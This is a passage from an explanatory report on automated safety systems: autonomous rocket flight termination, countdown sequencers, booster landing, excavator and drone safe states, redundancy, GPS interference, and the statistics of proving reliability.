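An onboard system responds faster, so the lines can be drawn closer to the places they protect, which gives the rocket more room to fly. In *New automated system ensures launch safety*, Gifford reports that Colonel Andy Wulfestieg, then chief of safety at Vandenberg, said the change removes some of the "conservative assumptions" that signal delays and the officer's response time required.

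Destruct lines alone do not work for a whole flight to orbit, because the impact point may have to pass over land. Analysts therefore also use gates, which are lines that the rocket may cross only if it meets a condition. For example, a rocket launched from Florida may need to be performing normally before its impact point crosses Europe or Africa.

As the rocket approaches orbit, its impact point moves ahead faster and faster, then disappears because the rocket's path no longer meets the Earth. At a perigee check gate, the software instead calculates the perigee, the lowest point of the orbit, and checks that it is high enough. A small change in speed moves the perigee a long way. A rocket flying level at 200 kilometres and 7.70 kilometres per second has a calculated perigee about 90 kilometres below the Earth's surface, so it will come down. At 7.78 kilometres per second, only 1% faster,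 the perigee is about 170 kilometres above the surface, and the rocket will stay up for at least a while.

The system disarms itself once the rocket passes the safing gate, because the rocket no longer threatens the people along its path and blowing it up in orbit would endanger satellites.

The rules also have to cover missing data. If the last good reading puts the impact point 20 kilometres from a destruct line, and the rocket can move that point at most 4 kilometres per second, the point cannot reach the line for at least five seconds. The system can wait that long for the data to return, an allowance safety engineers call "green time". If satellite positioning fails for longer, the system's response depends on the inertial sensors and the rules for that flight.

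### Rules that people write beforehand

An autonomous flight safety system (AFSS) is scripted automation. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) describes the software that several American rockets use or plan to use. A core programme evaluates the rules, and a "wrapper" around it connects it to a particular rocket. A separate file, the mission data load, contains the lines, gates and limits for each flight. Engineers can predict from the rules when the software should end a simulated flight, then run the simulation to check that it does. The Vandenberg range gives launch companies a template of test cases for these checks.

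The people who once prepared rules for the officer now prepare them for the software. In Herman's article *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*, Howard Schindzielorz, chief engineer of the Air Force wing that ran Cape Canaveral's range, said the change "essentially shifts the workload to the front-end of the launch process."

Even when people can inspect the rules, the rules or the software may contain errors. Cherry and Russett, who work in safety at Vandenberg, recommend the third release of the core programme partly because it corrects errors in the first two.

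Software also cannot follow an instruction to use sound judgment. An officer could destroy a rocket because it was obviously tumbling, but an engineer has to define tumbling for the software beforehand, by setting how fast and for how long a rocket must turn. The software then applies that limit on every flight, including any for which the limit is wrong.

### Sixteen range systems or five

Engineers studied autonomous termination systems in the early 2000s, and two companies, ATK and SpaceX, demonstrated them in the mid-2010s. A launch first relied on one on 19 February 2017, when a SpaceX Falcon 9 carried cargo to the International Space Station. General Jay Raymond, who then led Air Force Space Command, said the system would mean fewer radars and less data from the rocket, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*. The rocket's first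 stage landed at Cape Canaveral a few minutes after lift-off. Herman notes that automatic systems can deal with several objects in flight at once, which matters when a company wants to land two or more boosters together.

In 2022 General Stephen Purdy, then the commander at Cape Canaveral, estimated that the range had to use or staff about 16 systems, such as radars and transmitters, for a launch with a ground-commanded system, and about five for a launch with an AFSS. Space Systems Command expected to free only 13 staff once every company had switched, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The larger gain was in time, because crews no longer had to reconfigure all that equipment between launches.

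Launches from the two ranges rose from about 10 a year in the mid-2010s to more than 100 in the mid-2020s, according to *Enabling Massive Gains in U.S. Launch Frequency* (Schill, 2026). Schill, a Space Force officer who commanded a launch squadron, calls the change of safety system crucial to this increase, but he also credits shared investment in launch pads and simpler licensing. Much of the demand came from companies building large satellite networks. The AFSS removed a bottleneck, but it can't explain the tenfold increase by itself.

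Raymond required the change in a November 2019 memo. Defense Daily (2020) describes the aim as to make all launches autonomous by the start of fiscal year 2026. Space Launch Delta 30, which runs the Vandenberg range, gives the deadline as 1 October 2025 for space launches from both ranges.

Not all launches had switched to automatic systems by the deadline. United Launch Alliance obtained waivers for a small number of later launches. Some other parts of the Defense Department could not fit automatic systems to the vehicles they test, so the Space Force agreed to keep ground-commanded flight termination available until October 2030. Schill points out that this reduces the savings, since the ranges still have to maintain the old equipment.

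### A display without a destruct button

Range staff still follow the flight. Space Launch Delta 30 requires launch companies to give them a live display on launch day, and publishes a template for it. According to a Space Systems Command instruction, such a display typically shows the impact point on a moving map, with the planned path and the limits. It also shows whether the system is safe, is switched off or has given the command to destroy the rocket.

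A government representative watches the system's status on the display until the countdown reaches zero and can warn the launch company by voice link if something is wrong, so that the company can hold the launch. After lift-off, staff can use the display to tell emergency services where debris may fall and to notify headquarters, but they cannot end the flight. Wulfestieg told Gifford that the range's command transmitters cannot terminate a rocket that carries an AFSS.

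The display's required speed reflects this. The instruction says a total delay of less than five seconds should be adequate for most launches, with a new reading at least every two and a half seconds. In the earlier example, the impact point moves nearly 14 kilometres in five seconds. A display with that delay can show a rescue team roughly where to go, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to destroy a rocket near a town.

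### Starship's slow break-up

The automatic safety system on SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, was slow to destroy the rocket on its first full test flight, from Texas on 20 April 2023. The two stages had failed to separate and the rocket had begun to tumble. SpaceX said in a statement reported by the magazine Aerospace America that the system "automatically issued a destruct command" and that all the detonators fired, but that there was an "unexpected delay" before the rocket broke up. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds. According to CBS News, the rocket had reached just over 24 miles and fallen to about 18 by the time it exploded.

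The software had recognised the failure and sent the command, but the charges did not destroy the rocket promptly. An officer with a key would have set off the same charges and had the same problem. The 40-second delay did no harm to the public on this flight, which was over the Gulf of Mexico, but it could have been far too long if the engines had still been pushing the rocket towards a town.

The FAA closed its investigation in September 2023 with a list of 63 corrective actions, including more testing of the safety system. SpaceX strengthened the system, and on the second flight that November, the system destroyed the upper stage after the stage broke a flight rule.

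Even prompt destruction leaves debris. In January 2025 another Starship broke up and dropped burning pieces over the Turks and Caicos Islands, and SpaceX later reported that the safety system had triggered as intended. After the next flight, in March, people in Florida saw wreckage falling, and Michigan Public's *SpaceX's latest Starship test flight ends with another explosion* (2025) reported that it was not immediately clear whether the safety system had destroyed the spacecraft. Analysts have to consider where the pieces would fall when they choose the rules. A heading in the FAA guide reads "Abort should never increase risk," and breaking up a rocket directly above people could increase it.

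### The healthy rocket that Kairos's rules destroyed

The opposite error destroyed Kairos, a small rocket built by the Japanese company Space One, on its first flight in March 2024. The onboard system blew it up about five seconds after lift-off, with a government satellite aboard. The company's investigation found no fault in the rocket's equipment. The first stage had produced slightly less thrust than engineers had predicted, so the rocket was flying slower than the safety rules allowed.

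A small percentage loss of thrust causes a larger percentage loss of speed because some of the thrust is needed just to offset the rocket's weight. Suppose a rocket's thrust is twice its weight. Half of the thrust holds the rocket up, and the other half accelerates it. If the thrust is 3% too low, the accelerating half loses the full amount, and the rocket is about 6% slower than planned. If an engineer had set the system to allow a 5% speed error, thinking that limit generous for a 3% error in thrust, the system would end the flight.

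The software followed its rules. Anyone could have read the limit beforehand and predicted the result, but nobody had noticed that the limit did not fit the actual motor. An officer might have given the rocket a few more seconds because it was climbing straight, but an officer working to the same limit might also have destroyed it, since five seconds is very little time to judge that a limit is wrong.

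People on the ground have also destroyed a healthy rocket. In May 2017 Rocket Lab's Electron, which launches small satellites, was flying normally on its first test from New Zealand. At about 224 kilometres, safety officials stopped receiving its data and, following their rules, ended the flight. Rocket Lab traced the loss of data to a contractor's misconfigured ground equipment. An onboard system does not rely on a radio link to the ground, so the same mistake could not have ended the flight. Electron switched to an onboard system in December 2019. That system still depends on correct settings, as Kairos showed, but those settings are now in the file on the rocket.

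### Why a crew changes the design

Systems that automatically destroy uncrewed rockets are designed above all to fire when they should. After some serious internal errors, their software destroys the rocket rather than doing nothing, according to NASA. That priority is wrong for a crewed flight, because destroying a healthy rocket could kill the astronauts aboard, while destroying a healthy cargo rocket costs money.

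Adding a second unit helps with only one of the two possible errors. Suppose each unit has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to fire when it should, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing when it should not. (Real systems have to be far more reliable.) If either unit can destroy the rocket and their faults are independent, the chance that both fail to fire is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000

But the chance that at least one fires by mistake is about

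1/1,000 + 1/1,000 = 1 in 500

The second unit makes a necessary destruction more certain but roughly doubles the risk of an accidental one. In a bulletin on reusing such systems for crewed rockets, NASA (2023) says that protection against accidental firing has to be inside each unit. Where firing would kill the crew, NASA requires the firing circuits on a crewed rocket to withstand any two faults without going off.

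If a crew is aboard, the software may also have to delay the explosion so that their capsule can separate and get clear. During a three-second delay, the impact point in the earlier example moves 8 kilometres if the engines keep running, and analysts have to account for this when they set the destruct lines. According to the 2024 bulletin, designers should also consider how visible the system's decisions should be to people during a launch, and whether people should be able to command or override it.

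NASA's Artemis II, which sent four astronauts around the Moon, kept the older arrangement, in which engineers on the ground could send a signal to destroy the rocket (KTVU, *Artemis II*, 2026). On launch day, 1 April 2026, a communication fault affected that system. NASA could not launch without assurance that it would work, even if the rocket itself was in perfect condition. Engineers checked the system with hardware from the Space Shuttle programme and cleared the problem in about 15 minutes (Baehr, *NASA turns to space shuttle relic amid high-stakes Artemis II launch trouble*, 2026). An onboard system would not have depended on that link, but it would have had to meet NASA's stricter rules against accidental firing.

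### Automatic countdowns and aborts

Computers took over the last minutes of the countdown long before they took over flight termination. In those minutes, valves must close, tanks reach the right pressure and power switch from the ground to the rocket, in the right order and at the right moment. On Artemis II, an automatic control programme called the ground launch sequencer began running the countdown ten minutes before the planned lift-off, according to NASA's log of the day.

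The sequencer compares each reading with its limits and stops the countdown if any reading is outside them. On many liquid-fuelled rockets, it can still do this after the engines have started, because clamps hold the rocket down for a few seconds while the engines build up thrust. A person could not read hundreds of pressures and temperatures in that time. Scientific American's *Unlucky number 13* reports that the automatic system stopped the first attempt to launch Starship's 13th test flight when the countdown reached zero, just as the booster's engines were starting to fire, and that the rocket stayed upright and intact on the pad. Solid-fuel motors can't be checked this way, because nobody can turn them off after ignition.

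Japan's space agency, JAXA, went furthest in reducing the launch crew. Its Epsilon, a solid-fuel rocket for small satellites, performed many of its own checks before launch. Eight people worked in the control room for its first flight in 2013, compared with about 150 for JAXA's larger H-IIA. Automation accounts for only part of that gap, because the two rockets differ greatly in size and complexity. The count also excludes the people who assembled the rocket, tracked it and kept the area clear.

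On the first launch attempt, on 27 August 2013, the automatic system stopped the countdown with 19 seconds left because the rocket appeared to be tilted. The rocket was standing normally, but its data reached the ground computer about 0.07 seconds later than the computer was programmed to receive it, so the check produced a false error. JAXA corrected the timing and launched the rocket successfully on 14 September.

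Epsilon's false alarm delayed its launch by 18 days, whereas the one on Kairos destroyed the rocket and its satellite. Engineers can set cautious limits for a countdown because they can usually postpone the launch. After lift-off, a cautious limit protects people on the ground but puts the rocket at greater risk.

### Landing and catching a booster

No one flies a returning booster by remote control. It has to start its engines at almost exactly the right moment, because starting too early wastes fuel and starting too late means a crash. If a booster falls at speed v and its engines slow it by a metres per second in every second, it needs a height of

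v² ÷ (2 × a)

to stop. At 300 metres per second, with a at 20, that is 2,250 metres. If the booster keeps falling at the same speed and the engines start one second late, it has only 1,950 metres left and hits the ground at about 110 metres per second.

Starship's booster returns to the launch tower, where two mechanical arms catch it. Before the first catch in October 2024, SpaceX said the flight director had to send a manual command before the booster finished the engine burn that turns it back towards the tower. If the command did not arrive, or if automatic checks found a problem with the booster or tower, the booster would steer for the sea. The first attempt succeeded. On the next flight, the automatic checks found a problem with the tower and sent the booster to the water.

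The flight director therefore decides whether the booster may return to the tower, and the software carries out the catch with no input from the director during the last seconds of the landing. SpaceX also set the booster to head away from the tower and the equipment around it by default, which protects them if the director or the radio link fails.

### What people still decide

People decide what counts as an acceptable launch. On government launches from the two American ranges, the range commander or a delegate approves the flight rules, the safety conditions for launch and any waivers that affect public safety. For commercial launches that the FAA licenses, the range gives the company a simple red or green signal, according to Space Systems Command.

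Weather rules set fixed limits for wind, cloud and lightning, but forecasters must still judge whether conditions will stay within them. The launch director asks each team whether it is ready and gives the final go. Until the last moments, people can call a hold for reasons that no sensor flags, such as a boat in the danger area or a reading within limits that looks odd to an engineer who knows the rocket.

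Automation can stop a launch in a fraction of a second, but the pad crew must then make the rocket safe, which is some of the most dangerous work of the day. The rocket may be full of propellant, and if its condition is unknown, the range assumes that it could lift off without warning. Any failure to ignite properly counts as a possible delayed ignition for 30 minutes, unless staff establish sooner that the ignition has definitely failed. The termination system stays ready to fire until they confirm that the rocket is no longer set up for launch. For a rocket with solid-fuel stages or starters, they then make sure that the ignition circuit is off and turn a mechanical device that keeps the destruct charges from firing. If normal methods do not work, a bomb disposal team takes over.

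People also decide when a rocket may fly again after a failure. After Starship's first flight, the FAA said the rocket could return to flight only if the agency found that nothing related to the mishap affected public safety, Good Morning America reported. People also have to work out what went wrong, such as charges that were too weak on Starship or a wrong limit on Kairos, and decide how much to change.

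### Whether learned AI takes part

The published descriptions of these systems don't include learned control. The AFSS applies rules, and a countdown sequencer follows a list of steps and limits. Lars Blackmore, who led work on landing the Falcon 9 at SpaceX, has described software that repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to find a path to the landing site within the limits of the engines and fuel. The software calculates a new path each time, using equations that engineers wrote.

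The check that stopped Epsilon's first countdown compared a reading with a limit. That does not require artificial intelligence, though news reports in 2013 said the rocket had it because it could check itself. Engineers traced the false alarm to a timing difference that they could measure and correct.

Learned control would add little to flight termination at present. Rockets seldom stray, so there are few real examples to train a model on, and each new design fails in its own way. The physics of a falling object, by contrast, is well known, and safety analysts can agree on a line on a map months before launch.

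## What the machine can fall back on when something fails

When a hose bursts on an excavator, the machine can usually stop where it is. An aircraft with a failed sensor has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, while the safety system on an uncrewed rocket can destroy it over empty sea. These differences largely explain why the operator's role varies between fields.

### Safe states compared

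The ISO safety standard *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017, revised 2019), which covers autonomous machines, defines a safe state as one in which the risk of a harmful event is acceptable, whether or not the machine is running. In a "halted state", all motion has stopped and an operator has to act before it resumes. Halting is usually the quickest way to make an excavator safe.

| Machine | Usual safe state | Time to reach it | Cost of a false alarm |
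|---|---|---|---|
| Excavator | Standing still | A few seconds | A little lost digging |
| Cargo aircraft | Parked after a landing | Minutes to hours | A diversion |
| Uncrewed rocket | Destruction over an empty area | Usually seconds | The rocket and its cargo |

Suppose a remote supervisor needs a minute to understand a failure from the camera pictures. If an excavator has already stopped by itself, a minute is soon enough, so the supervisor can be in another town. A minute is far too long when a rocket's impact point is seconds from a destruct line. The FAA guide on flight abort says that when a person takes part in the decision, their delay is usually the longest and is hard to predict. Launch companies and ranges therefore settle the abort rules before lift-off.

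After a failure on an aircraft, there may be plenty of time to think, but a person or an automated system has to keep making decisions until the aircraft has landed and stopped. In the next half hour, fog may close the nearest airport or a second part may fail. Garmin Autoland can make these decisions for small aircraft, but only in an emergency. On routine flights the companies keep a person in charge, and a remote pilot can do that job only while the radio link works.

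### When the usual safe state is dangerous

An excavator that stops on a wet slope may slide. Engineers can address some of this danger in the machine's design. The 2017 standard requires an autonomous machine to stay safe if its brakes lose their stored energy, a single electronic fault affects its steering controller, or its electrical power suddenly fails. One safeguard is to use springs to apply the brakes and oil pressure to hold them off, so that an oil leak applies them.

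If the excavator stops across a haul road, it is in the path of trucks that may be carrying 290 tonnes each. Its own brakes can't prevent a collision then, so the site's control system has to hold the trucks, or a supervisor has to halt every machine at once. ISO requires remote supervisor systems to allow such a halt.

An excavator can handle the first minute of many failures alone, but someone then has to restart it, and often someone has to walk up to it and repair it, so people need to be nearby. *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline from the New South Wales Resources Regulator in Australia, warns that removing the driver can create new risks for maintenance workers. It adds that a fault may lead to a more serious incident when no driver is there to hear, feel or smell it developing.

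Destroying a rocket is safe only if the debris falls where nobody is. If there is a crew, their capsule also has to get away first. A crewed rocket is more like an aircraft in that some of its equipment has to keep working until the people aboard are safe.

A small delivery drone is an aircraft, but it can be more like an excavator. If its motors fail, a parachute can bring it down in seconds. A 5-kilogram drone that lands at 5 metres per second has an energy of

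½ × 5 × 5² ≈ 63 joules

which could hurt someone but probably wouldn't kill them. A 4-tonne Caravan coming down at the same speed would have 800 times as much. The drone's parachute isn't always safe either. From a height of 60 metres the descent takes 12 seconds, and in a wind of 8 metres per second the drone drifts nearly 100 metres, perhaps onto a motorway. Still, a company with small drones and quiet routes has less need of a person to rescue each flight than an airline does. What matters is how soon the machine can stop being dangerous, and flying makes that harder mainly for heavy aircraft.

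### Stopping distance and exclusion zones

Stopping an excavator also takes time and space. Its upper body turns on a pivot, and if the bucket is 10 metres from the pivot and the machine is turning 8 times a minute, the bucket moves at

2π × 10 × 8 ÷ 60 ≈ 8.4 metres per second

or about 30 kilometres an hour. If the sensors, software and valves together take half a second to respond to a person in the way, the bucket travels 4.2 metres before braking starts. Braking then takes v² ÷ (2 × a), the same formula as for a returning booster. If the brakes slow the bucket by 5 metres per second every second, that adds another 7 metres. The bucket therefore travels about 11 metres, more than a sixth of a full circle, after the person comes into view.

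All this takes about 2.2 seconds. Someone walking towards the machine at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.5 metres in that time, so the excavator has to detect them at least 13.5 metres from the pivot to stop before they reach the bucket's circle. That distance needs an extra margin for sensor errors. The bucket can hit a person who is already inside the circle even if the software has detected them. Site managers therefore need an exclusion zone, which people must stay out of while the machine is working.

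A specification sheet can omit the half-second because ISO measures an autonomous machine's braking only from the moment the brakes receive the command. The 2017 standard separately calls for suppliers to state the expected and maximum delay for their remote stop systems. Slow recognition also adds to the stopping distance. If a camera system takes one second longer to recognise a person crouching behind pipes, the bucket travels another 8.4 metres.

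Slowing the swing to 4 turns a minute cuts the bucket's stopping distance to about a third of the original, with 2.1 metres travelled during the delay and 1.8 metres while braking. An excavator could slow down whenever someone came near and swing at full speed the rest of the time. Bedrock says its machines need no barriers, so it has to rely on detecting people early enough. In effect, its exclusion zone moves with the machine.

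Mines mostly prefer to keep people and machines apart. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, recommends separating driverless machines from crewed ones where possible. PACE Today reports that a driverless haul truck collided with a water cart on a road they shared, slightly injuring the cart's driver. The cart had a system for showing the trucks' paths, but the driver did not know where this truck was about to go. Separation can't be complete because, as the NSW Resources Regulator points out, people still enter the driverless machines' zone to inspect and repair them and to maintain the roads.

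### Redundancy and shared errors

Since an aircraft can't stop in the air, engineers fit spare copies of the parts it can't fly without, which is called redundancy. With two altitude sensors, the software can detect that one is wrong when they disagree, but not which one. With three, it can use the middle reading, so a single wrong one does little harm. Three computers can similarly vote on each command.

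Actuators, the motors or cylinders that move the control surfaces, are harder to duplicate. If two actuators push on the same surface and one jams, it can hold the other back. Designers can give each actuator a way to disconnect, or divide the surface into separate pieces so that the remaining pieces can still steer the aircraft if one jams.

Suppose each of three computers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two of them fail is about

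3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million

because there are three possible pairs. But suppose 1 in 100 failures comes from a cause that all three computers share, such as an error in the software they all run. The chance that they all fail together is then

1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a million

That is more than 30 times the chance of two separate failures, and adding a fourth computer with the same software would not reduce it.

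The European rocket Ariane 5 had such a failure on its first flight in 1996. Its main and backup inertial units ran the same software, and both shut down within a fraction of a second of each other when a number related to the rocket's speed grew too large for the software to handle. In January 2018, another Ariane 5 took off on the wrong heading, which the FAA guide attributes to a software input error. Voting can't correct a wrong instruction that every computer receives. The guide would allow such a rocket to continue if it is otherwise working properly and the risk to people along its new path is acceptable.

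Learned control has the same weakness. If a neural network fails to detect gliders against bright cloud, three copies of it will all miss the same glider. Engineers gain more from adding a different kind of sensor, such as a radar beside the cameras, or software written by a separate team, than from adding another copy. Separate teams can still make the same mistake if they work from the same faulty specification. A pilot on board is a very different backup from another computer, though pilots also make errors.

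### Jammed and false satellite positions

Satellite positioning can cause a shared error in aircraft, excavators and rockets. The signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a transmitter can drown them out, which is called jamming. In spoofing, someone broadcasts counterfeit signals that make receivers calculate a false position. Jamming is easier to notice because the position disappears. Spoofing sometimes triggers no warning in the cockpit, according to the *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association. A second receiver of the same type offers little protection because it picks up the same signals.

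IATA uses data that aircraft record automatically, so its figures don't depend on crews filing reports. Aircraft lost the GPS signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and, provisionally, 57.1 in 2025. From August 2021 to December 2025, IATA counted about 1.5 million losses in 30.7 million flights, roughly one for every 20 flights. The share of flights that lost the signal may be smaller, because one flight can lose it several times. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) reports an estimate by Benoit Figuet, a researcher who tracks interference, that about 900 flights a day are affected by interference.

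Trends in GPS interference vary by region. bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026) reports that Latvia recorded 26 cases in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, but that the 848 cases in the first ten months of 2026 were nearly 28% fewer than a year earlier. IATA-ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) reports that interference has increased significantly since September 2025 in the Caribbean and several Latin American countries.

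On 9 November 2026, interference disrupted satellite-based approaches to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport for about 20 minutes. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) puts the number of aircraft affected across the region at about 80, while IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) puts it at about 50. Pilots of seven aircraft approaching Schiphol reported problems, and controllers helped them all land safely.

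#### Aircraft

An aircraft that loses its satellite position can continue on inertial sensors for a while. If a sensor's measurement of acceleration is wrong by b, a simple estimate of the position error after t seconds is

½ × b × t²

With b at 0.01 metres per second squared, the error is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Airliners carry much better sensors, but IATA found that receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover from interference. Inertial sensors alone can keep an aircraft roughly on its route but can't line it up with a runway. Crews therefore check their position against radio transmitters on the ground, ask controllers for headings, and land using the radio beams beside the runway.

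At a small airport without those beams, an automated Caravan would have to rely on its other sensors or divert. In May 2026 a King Air, a small twin-engine aircraft, crashed fatally while approaching Ruidoso, New Mexico. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference* says the investigators' preliminary report mentions GPS jamming, but such reports do not establish a cause.

A false position also causes errors in other equipment. Hunt describes cockpit warnings to "pull up" when the aircraft is at a safe height, and pilots who switch the alarm off. Ron Hay, the president of IFALPA, fears that pilots will stop trusting it. The response is also hard to automate. A pilot who can see flat sea below knows the warning is false. Software that always obeyed the warning would climb for no reason, and software that ignored it during interference could fly into a real hill.

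Interference can also make aircraft broadcast false positions or none at all, which weakens any detect-and-avoid system that has no radar.

#### Excavators and delivery drones

If jamming hides an excavator's position, the machine can stop, and the main loss is time. BSI's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), a British guide to the revised ISO standard, says its requirements ensure that a machine can stay safe even if one positioning mechanism fails. Spoofing could do more damage because the machine might keep digging. If false signals put the pivot 30 centimetres too high, the software will dig the trench 30 centimetres too deep while its readings match the plan. A sideways error could shift the boundary around Ana's gas main. A laser measurement to a fixed marker would reveal either error, if the software makes that check before digging.

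A small drone can land almost anywhere, but it needs to know where it is to choose a good spot. According to Lamprecht's *Dual Loss of Navigation Systems and Link*, a draft manual page for a delivery drone, the drone starts to land immediately if it loses both GPS and its radio link, unless the remote pilot intervenes. It can't hold its position on the way down, and the page lists minor injuries among the possible results.

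#### Rockets

A rocket usually reaches orbit in about ten minutes, so its inertial sensors have less time to drift than an airliner's. These sensors can also reveal a false satellite position, because a sudden jump in position won't match the acceleration they measure. If the safety system loses all its tracking data, it ends the flight unless the data returns within a set period called the "green time".

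The FAA guide explains that the length of the green time is hard to choose because the rocket may have failed or may be flying perfectly with a broken sensor. Destroying a healthy rocket adds risk even over open ocean, where debris could hit ships or aircraft. If tracking data are lost while debris would fall on a populated area, the guide recommends waiting until a rocket flying normally would have passed it. For an impact point moving at 10 kilometres per second across an island 200 kilometres wide, that could mean flying without data for up to 20 seconds.

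## Whether a machine can be shown safe before the operator leaves

If an automatic landing system fails while a pilot is in the cockpit, the pilot can usually take over and land. With nobody in the cockpit, the same fault could destroy the aircraft, so the system has to fail far less often. A company that wants to remove the operator therefore has to prove much more than one that only wants to assist the operator. Reliable first flew an aircraft with nobody aboard in 2019, but approval for such flights is still years away.

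### How rarely an aircraft may fail

The FAA's guidance for designers of small aircraft, *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), sets stricter limits on the probability of failures with worse effects. A "major" failure significantly reduces safety margins, and a "catastrophic" one normally destroys the aircraft and kills several people. The limit for each possible catastrophic failure ranges from 1 in a million per flight hour for light aircraft with one piston engine to 1 in a billion for commuter aircraft.

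The Caravan has one turbine engine and weighs about 4 tonnes, which puts it in the second-strictest of the four classes. The limit in that class is 1 in 100 million for a catastrophic failure and 1 in 100,000 for a major one. If losing the automatic landing system is a major failure when a pilot can take over and a catastrophic one when nobody can, removing the pilot makes the limit 1,000 times stricter. A remote pilot could justify a less strict limit, but only for faults that leave the radio link working and enough time to use it.

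The limits come from accident records. Light single-engine aircraft had about one fatal accident for every 10,000 hours they flew in poor visibility, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. The FAA assumed that a typical aircraft has ten possible catastrophic failures and shared the risk equally among them:

1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in a million

An automated aircraft probably has more than ten, because software and radio links do work that a pilot's eyes and hands used to do. The FAA allows for stricter limits on aircraft with many more.

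### Limits for rockets and machinery

The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft on flight safety systems, gives the limit on expected public casualties from a whole rocket launch as 0.0001, or an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches. The risk to any one person must be no more than 1 in a million.

Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 20 chance of straying and would then cause 0.05 casualties on average if nothing destroyed it. The expected number of casualties is 1/20 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which is 25 times the limit of 0.0001. A termination system that works nine times in ten reduces this to 0.00025, which is still too high. One that works 999 times in 1,000 reduces it to 0.0000025. Analysts must then add the risk from debris when the system does work.

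The FAA requires a "highly reliable" system if a foreseeable failure could cause more than 0.01 casualties on average, as this one could. An older federal launch rule, *Section 417.309* (on LegalFix), required a reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence. The draft circular allows 0.9 at the same confidence for less dangerous rockets.

Machinery makers use ISO 13849, a standard for the parts of a control system that keep people safe. It has five performance levels, from a to e. Level d allows at most 1 dangerous failure in a million hours, and level e at most 1 in 10 million hours. Designers choose a level by considering how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. These figures mostly concern faults in the control equipment, and a camera system in working order can still fail to recognise a person crouching behind pipes.

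### What a clean record proves

Suppose a machine has worked for T hours without a failure. If it fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of such a clean record is

e^(−λT)

The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is the one for which e^(−λT) = 0.05. Solving for λ gives

λ = 2.996 ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. The real rate may be far lower, but the record can't show that.

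Joby says its system has flown 800 automated hours. Even if none of those hours included a failure, which Joby has not claimed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 ÷ 800, or about 4 failures per 1,000 hours. With one failure, it would be 4.7 ÷ 800, or about 6 per 1,000 hours.

American small aircraft have roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that an automated aircraft does no worse, a company would need 300,000 hours without a fatal accident, 375 times Joby's total. For a limit of one fatal accident per billion hours, it would need 3 billion hours without one, which would take a single aircraft flying day and night about 342,000 years.

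For a system that acts once per flight, testers count trials instead of hours. If the system works with probability p on each trial, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. For p = 0.999, that chance falls to 5% after 2,995 trials.

| Target | Evidence needed at 95% confidence, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Termination system, 0.9 reliability | 29 trials |
| Termination system, 0.999 reliability | 2,995 trials |
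| Fatal accidents no more frequent than in small aircraft | 300,000 hours |
| Machinery control, level d | 3 million hours |
| Catastrophic failure, Caravan's class | 300 million hours |
| Catastrophic failure, commuter aircraft | 3 billion hours |

Running 2,995 trials would take 30 years at 100 launches a year, and most launches test only whether the system leaves a healthy rocket alone. The older rule therefore required a predicted reliability, which engineers calculate from tests and analysis of the parts.

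Evidence of safety is much easier to gather for mining trucks. If each of Caterpillar's 827 driverless trucks works 6,000 hours a year, the fleet accumulates about 5 million hours. A year without a dangerous control failure would support level d, at least for trucks with the same equipment on similar roads.

### Why hours with a safety pilot count for less

The 3 ÷ T rule assumes that the failure rate is constant, the machine stays the same, the test hours resemble future work and somebody notices every failure. Test programmes usually break several of these assumptions. Each change to the machine or its software can remove a fault or add one. Xwing's system had already made 250 autonomous flights when Joby bought it in 2024, according to Case, so Joby's total of more than 400 flights probably includes many with older software.

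A safety pilot makes the test record harder to interpret. If the pilot takes over, nobody knows whether the machine would have recovered by itself. A cautious analyst counts every takeover as a failure, which may exaggerate the danger. If the pilot never takes over, the record is better evidence, but the pilot may still have helped in other ways, such as advising against a flight in bad weather. Analysts also learn little from the test about a lost radio link if everyone knows that the person on board can land.

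Rose estimates that several thousand hours can prove a failure rate of no more than 1 in 100. The formula puts the limit at 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 hours without a failure. Rose's more pessimistic estimate makes sense if conditions during those hours were easier than in the service that would follow.

### Why more testing does not close the gap

The best-known statement of the problem is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. It considers a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would have to run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

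They also examined a quicker approach, in which engineers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because the bugs that remain late in testing rarely cause a failure.

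Having separate teams write versions of the same software doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli pointed out that no practical experiment can show that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates.

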